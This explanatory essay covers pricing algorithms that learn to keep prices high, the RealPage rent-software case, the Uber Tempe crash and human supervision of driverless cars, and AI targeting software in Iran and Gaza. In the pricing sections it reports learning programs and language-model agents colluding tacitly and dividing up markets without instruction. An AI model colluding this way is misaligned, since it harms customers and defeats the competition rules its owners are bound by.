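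Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way for each program to exploit its partner's finished table. On average, the best plan would have raised profit by 17.5%, so the partner's reactions would not deter a firm that planned ahead. The figure was 10.4% in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule. Calvano and colleagues had estimated the average missed profit at 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the kind of cheating each study allowed for. They read the earlier estimate as covering a single departure from the usual prices, while theirs covered a program that keeps undercutting. They think prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find the better plan.

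Pricing programs can, in principle, learn to punish undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms adopt the harshest punishment, which is to charge the competitive price forever after any undercutting. Still, the 2026 tests are more thorough than the original one, and in light of them punishment seems a weaker explanation of these particular high prices than it did in 2020.

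Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator would need to know which explanation is right. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes finding and dismantling the learned punishments that sustain high prices. That would achieve little if the programs had merely stopped searching for better prices.

### From the simulation to real markets

Learning was slow, taking about 850,000 periods at typical settings, or eight years for a shop that changed its price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms can train a program in a simulation before using it.

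Training in advance is of limited help because each program learns to fit one partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that new partners eliminated 80% of the price increase when learning was switched off. Programs trained separately would therefore have to keep learning in the real market for perhaps 20,000 periods, or about ten weeks at one price every five minutes.

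The results also depend on how the programmer sets up the learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices fell to less than a quarter of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level when they gave the programs 200 possible prices without lengthening the training. They also describe work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose short-sighted programs priced competitively if they worked out, after each period, what every other price would have earned. Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, answer that programs which explore at random do learn to collude. Both findings can be true, so the outcome is partly a design choice. A company that buys pricing software could ask the vendor which learning method the software uses.

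Language models weaken the objection about training time, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had such models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up the products between them without exchanging messages. An owner could therefore cause the problem through one badly chosen phrase in a model's instructions without ever learning of it.

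### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce, mainly because firms rarely disclose what software they use. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) worked around this problem in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. They used price records from the German Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. These records are publicly available, according to a paper of the same title by Clark and Ershov (2023).

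The group did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for signs of it in price records. A station that lets a program set its prices is likely to change them more often and to react faster when a nearby station changes its own. They tested each station's record for an abrupt and lasting change in this behavior, and most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software spread.

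Simply comparing stations with and without the software could still mislead. A station might buy it because local business was already improving, in which case its margin, the difference between its price and its costs, would have risen anyway. The group therefore used decisions at each petrol brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt the software. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its choice depends less on conditions at any one of them.

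In an earlier working paper on the same market, Assad reported that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. For example, a margin of 8 cents per litre would rise to slightly more than 10.

If the software only helped a station forecast demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern is consistent with programs learning to keep prices high together, but does not prove that they did, because nobody outside the companies examined the programs. A simpler possibility is that two neighbours with the same supplier raised prices because of how that supplier designed its product. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems.

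### Cartel law and the missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two firms usually break no law if they watch each other's prices and separately decide to keep their own high. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities tolerate this partly because they think people rarely manage it without talking, and partly because a remedy is hard to devise. Their programs kept prices high without communicating, and left no message or instruction for an investigator to find.

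The case resembles the responsibility gap, since no person chose the high prices. The programs serve their owners' wish for profit but do not respond to society's reasons for banning cartels. The owners still share some of the blame, because they chose to let a program experiment on their customers, and since 2020 they have been able to read that such programs may learn to keep prices high. A manager whose margins jump after both she and her only rival install such software has good reason to ask why, even if the law does not require it.

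Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand the pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with human managers. Later work shows that authorities would have to test competitors' programs together, because they might wrongly clear a program tested alone. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran their trained programs against opponents with fixed rules, prices rose only about 16% of the way to the monopoly level, compared with 67% when the programs ran against their original partners.

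### RealPage and shared data

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. Its case is legally easier because people knowingly gave their data to a common vendor. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, collected confidential information from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The products then used this information to recommend rents to the same landlords.

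Every landlord signed a contract with RealPage, so prosecutors could point to agreements. They alleged that the landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and to use a product that aligned their prices. They also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above what a competitive market would produce, and that landlords discussed pricing at meetings RealPage hosted. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew the purpose of the arrangement and talked of "a rising tide" that would lift everyone's rents.

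The department sued in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025), but it must change its software:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
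- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from a current lease.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any landlord who wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must set the terms individually.
- Any limit on how far the software can lower a rent must apply equally to increases.

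A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. The twelve-month rule is based on lease length, since only about 7% of leases run longer than a year.

The antitrust lawyer Lee Hepner called the settlement a sham. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" he said, according to Common Dreams. Calvano and colleagues' simulations partly support his objection, because their programs reached high prices using only information that any competitor could see. The settlement stops landlords from sharing confidential data, which was the clearest wrong, but it may not bring rents all the way down to the competitive level.

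Renters got money from the landlords instead. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class-action settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the settling companies. They are landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing, and RealPage is not among them.

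Several states are still pursuing claims against RealPage. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage's software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage argued that the federal settlement made the states' claims pointless, which the states dispute, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia has its own case, but a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

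### State laws on pricing algorithms

New York and California each enacted a law on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York's law targets software that gathers rents or lease terms from several residential landlords, analyses them and recommends rents to those landlords.

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, even if the data is public. A company may not use or distribute such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it may not coerce another company into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint has to make an agreement plausible but need not rule out that the companies acted independently.

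Both laws address the RealPage arrangement, in which competitors rely on a common program. Two petrol stations that use the same software supplier might fall under California's law if a court found an agreement between them. Two stations that each trained their own program and fed it only the prices on the other's sign would probably break neither law.

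## The Tempe driverless car death and the human supervisor

Companies that test driverless cars on public roads usually keep a person on the loop, sitting in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software makes a mistake. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Her death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

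The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data and video that Uber supplied.

### The last six seconds

The car had a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. When these sensors detected an object, the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane.

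Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. To predict Herzberg's path, it would have had to classify her as a pedestrian and keep that classification, but it never classified her as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
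|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

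The sensors followed Herzberg the whole time, so the failure was in how the software used their data. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided hitting her.

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such an emergency the software held off braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. Uber used the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound or light alerted the operator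 that it had begun.

After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The pause probably did less harm than the limit on braking and the four seconds of changing classifications. Uber's software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reduced the car's speed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. The car was travelling at 43 mph at that point, so it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

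### What the operator was doing

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

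Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but its data showed no activity at the time. According to NHPR, her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee.

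An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before it hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking.

The public had reason to think otherwise, because Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much better lit than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving towards a colleague in dark clothes could see her from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not how soon a driver at normal speed would have spotted her.

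### How the other safeguards disappeared

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the recording easier, and the change let the company run more cars. It also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the phone. Toyota, Nissan and Ford's partner Argo AI all used two people, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*.

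The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the system also either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting commands, so the technical obstacles could be overcome.

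That left only Vasquez to prevent a crash, and Uber rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention. Managers could watch the recordings from inside the cars but usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

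### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of supervision fails. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. Uber did this with pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Its software made almost no allowance for them, although operators encountered them routinely and Uber used moving dummies to train operators to watch for them.

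People are especially bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Uber allowed its operators to drive for up to ten hours, with a break after at most four and a half. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

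The programme was playing before Vasquez reached a public road, so the half-hour limit does not explain what she did. Automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it has worked so far, is a more likely explanation. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. Improving software that still needs a supervisor can therefore make the supervisor less useful.

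Managers can become complacent too. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to the report that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well.

Bainbridge's advice closely fits the Tempe crash. She wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, but Uber's software began its one-second pause silently. She also held that if a process can go wrong within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and left a person to deal with it.

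When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking. It tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the criminal case to the attorney of a neighbouring county. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The case then went back to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

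In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also made her liable for the victims' economic losses. Her lawyer had argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

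The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Visual Expert, a website about human perception, called this conclusion astonishing, because the NTSB had itself explained how poorly people monitor reliable machines. The site overstates its case by describing Vasquez as the "sole" cause. But the NTSB did put the most predictable failure first and treat the decisions that made it dangerous as secondary.

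According to the NTSB, Arizona also contributed to the crash by supervising the tests too loosely. It had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before testing began. Federal safety assessments were voluntary, and in June 2019, 21 states still had no rules on testing automated vehicles.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the idea after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly protects the technology's reputation, while the people who designed and managed the system escape attention.

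Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the filters, but newspapers focused on human error.

Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and its operators had no way to know that it had malfunctioned. Investigators had already spent months on the causes before the accidents became public, and the press blamed the computer. The Tempe death was publicized immediately, and within days the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

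There is a good case for blaming Vasquez. Uber had trained her, banned phones and told her that the software was unfinished. She needed only to look up and brake, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had to interpret misleading instruments. Research on vigilance does more to excuse a wandering mind than to excuse looking away for 26.5 seconds, as she had on the same stretch of road earlier that evening. She had enough control in the last seconds before the crash to be responsible for failing to use it.

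Uber's managers had more control than Vasquez did over whether such a failure would kill someone. They could have kept the second operator, reviewed the recordings or delayed testing until the Volvo's own brakes worked alongside the software. They also knew that operators used their phones. They therefore share responsibility with Vasquez, but went largely unpunished. Elish's concept explains why only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, but it should not be used to clear her, because she deserved part of the blame.

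### Waymo's remote helpers

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, met the same problem years before the Tempe crash. Its volunteer test drivers often became distracted or tired even when told to pay attention, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022). The company concluded that the safest solution was a car that never needed a person to take over. It still used backup drivers in testing, and one of them fell asleep before a crash. Its robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

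Remote workers still help these cars. When the software encounters something unusual, it can send a request to a worker, who looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and answers. In May 2024 Waymo compared this to phoning a friend. The worker can provide information, such as whether a lane is closed, but the software weighs it alongside its own information and remains in control of the driving.

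A remote helper would have been little use to Herzberg, because Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to call anyone. Remote assistance works for confusing situations in which a car can safely stop and wait, but the software has to handle emergencies. This division is close to the one Bainbridge recommended.

Waiting is harmless only if few cars do it at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm this. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

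Suppose 20 helpers each take half a minute to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait seven and a half minutes. Even if the helpers are as attentive as ever, there are too few of them to handle a problem that affects the whole fleet at once.

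In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

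These failures have to be weighed against how often the cars hurt people. According to Waymo's own analysis, its driverless cars are in far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

The comparison does not prove that taking the supervisor out of a car makes it safer. Uber's 2018 software would have been more dangerous with nobody in the driver's seat, and Waymo spent years testing with backup drivers before it removed them. But if Waymo's analysis is right, less human control over each action can come with fewer injuries when the software is good enough. Software with a lower average injury rate can still make rare mistakes that a human driver would be unlikely to make, such as trying to get around a police roadblock. When Waymo's cars made that mistake, there was no operator in the driver's seat to blame, and California imposed its restriction on the company.

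## Targeting software and the humans who approve strikes

Some armed forces use software to suggest targets and have a person approve each strike. The approval protects nobody if the officer has no time to check the target or no information to check it against, even though having a human in the loop sounds stricter than the arrangement in Tempe, where the car drove itself and the operator could only step in.

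The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used targeting software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* One strike that day hit an elementary school. By then, diplomats had been arguing for more than a decade about how much control people should keep over machines in war.

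### Human control or human judgment

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Richard Moyes, who helped found the group, and Heather Roff later defended the openness of the phrase.

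In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36 explained what it meant by meaningful human control. The operator needs adequate information about the target area and about why the system suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

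The American wording is looser because it lets officers exercise their judgment well before an attack, when they decide where, when and why to use a weapon, and because the appropriate level of judgment varies with the circumstances. A commander who switches on a battery that shoots down incoming rockets by itself may have exercised enough. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, American diplomats also raised a good objection to the word "control". An operator can control every part of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, if he just reflexively approves the strikes it recommends.

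Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a binding agreement to ensure meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to ensure human control over the rest.

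The United States has kept its own wording and prefers voluntary rules. Russia has dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no general legal standing. China has supported a ban, but it defined the banned weapons so narrowly, for example as impossible to switch off, that few armed forces would want them. Drafters in the talks have tried to satisfy both sides with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

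### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In 2023 the UN and the ICRC asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to NE Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. By August 2026 a group of government experts had drafted elements for one. The ICRC (2026) thought the draft needed additions but reflected real areas of agreement.

American and Russian diplomats then cut the text heavily in the last 15 hours of the September session, according to Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, which cites the Washington Post. They removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that each country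 brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

The lost requirement for human review would have mattered most for the software used in Iran. Under the definition used in the talks, autonomous weapons attack without human intervention. A program that recommends a target and leaves the attack to an officer falls outside that definition, so a treaty limited to such weapons might not cover it.

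The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

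*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

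The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The countries that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined those treaties. The American standard may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days, and the government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan.

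### How software recommends a target

The American program, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, began in 2017 as a project to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can ask for a list of missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance, and the program suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. After the strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In late 2024 it gained Anthropic's language model Claude, which could summarise documents for users. Anthropic has since lost its military work because it refused to help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and other companies,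 including OpenAI, are to take over its role.

Suppose an intercepted call, a drone image and an old database record all point to the same building. The targeting program combines them into a single entry, "naval headquarters", ranks it against other targets and recommends a weapon to destroy it. If the screen does not show how old each piece of evidence is, the officer cannot tell that the word "headquarters" came from the old database record. He may think the three sources confirm one another, although the call and the image would fit many other kinds of building.

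### Reviewer time per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours works out at one every 86 seconds. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* gives a figure for the opening half-day that works out at one strike every 48 seconds. Neither interval is the time an officer spent on a target, because many people can review targets at once. If *R* reviewers each work *h* hours on *N* targets, and *k* of them must look at each target, then

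minutes per reviewer per target = 60*Rh* / *kN*.

If 20 reviewers each work one twelve-hour shift to check 1,000 targets, and two of them must review every target, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes per target. For both reviewers to spend an hour on each target, the army would need about 167 people. The Pentagon has not published the real numbers.

Many of the sites struck on the first day were probably on lists that analysts had built up over years and military lawyers had examined, so their selection was less rushed than the pace suggests. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would normally look at such a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Targets that officers find during a war have no such history of review, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

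CSIS puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. If the same number of reviewers must check ten times as many targets, a target that once got an hour of review gets six minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted in O'Connor's (2026) *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, thinks review time is now so short that meaningful human control is becoming difficult to ensure.

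More time would help reviewers only if they had evidence independent of the software's database. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets, and 50 are wrong because the database is out of date. Reviewers who compare each target with recent photographs and catch 90% of the errors would approve 5 wrong targets. Reviewers who check the same database would approve nearly all 50, however long they took, because they would have the authority to refuse but see no reason to use it.

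### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts range from about 150 to about 180.

The school building had once been part of the base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated it from the base by 2016, according to Air Force Times, and the school had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, and the military relied on seven-year-old images, according to press reports collected by The Decoder.

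The accounts differ on how much the software contributed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Oman Observer's reprint, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who compile target lists.

In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry had blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, on the French site Developpez.com. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook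 India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People left a school in the database as a military site, and Maven reportedly adopted that classification, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. If so, the software may have worked as intended and still turned an outdated record into a recommendation that busy officers trusted. The September report deserves more weight on this point than the March ones because it draws on a later stage of the inquiry, but outsiders cannot check it against the findings.

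David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision on the strike. He may well be right, but that would not show that anyone had control. In the Delft philosophers' terms, the strike tracked a database entry rather than the building, and the officer's approval did not correct this.

The case also does not fit Matthias's responsibility gap, because the danger of relying on a seven-year-old photograph was predictable. Managers could have connected the analyst's tool to the target database, and commanders could have demanded a recent image before approving any fixed target. The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in *Iran* that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

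### Lavender and the Israeli army's reply

Lavender, an Israeli program, raised the same problem two years earlier with people instead of buildings. Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender rated how likely each resident was to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

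According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then let its staff treat the list almost as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Another program sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force could bomb him. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

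At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. A reviewer who checked only the target's sex would catch the women among them but none of the men.

The army denied most of this. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its analysts must examine each target independently, and its officers must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians every time.

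Part of the disagreement is about words, since a program that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list of suspects. The more important disagreement is about whether officers examined each name independently or glanced at it for 20 seconds. The army's reply mostly describes its rules, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate. A rule doesn't guarantee compliance, as with Uber's rule against phones in its test cars. Records of when each file was opened and approved would largely settle the question, but the army has not released them.

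Lavender's errors are also harder to find than the one at Minab. A recent photograph or an internet search could have revealed the school, but a photograph can't show whether a man belongs to an armed group. A reviewer would need hours of other intelligence work to check that independently.

### Can the software spare civilians?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the Minab strike. Satellite pictures showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The military already had computer vision that compares images of a site over time. But he says reviewers normally request that comparison only after they notice something odd, and reviewers with old information had little reason to request it. Software also does not get tired. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems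 For The Military* that fatigue and distress slow drone crews and lead them into mistakes.

This is a strong case for using software to check targets. It is a weaker case for using software to produce more of them. In figures from 2024 reported by Air Force Times, Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The program may have improved a great deal since, but even a more accurate one can do more harm if it leads to more attacks. The expected number of wrongful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate:

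| | Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| With the software | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Break-even | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |

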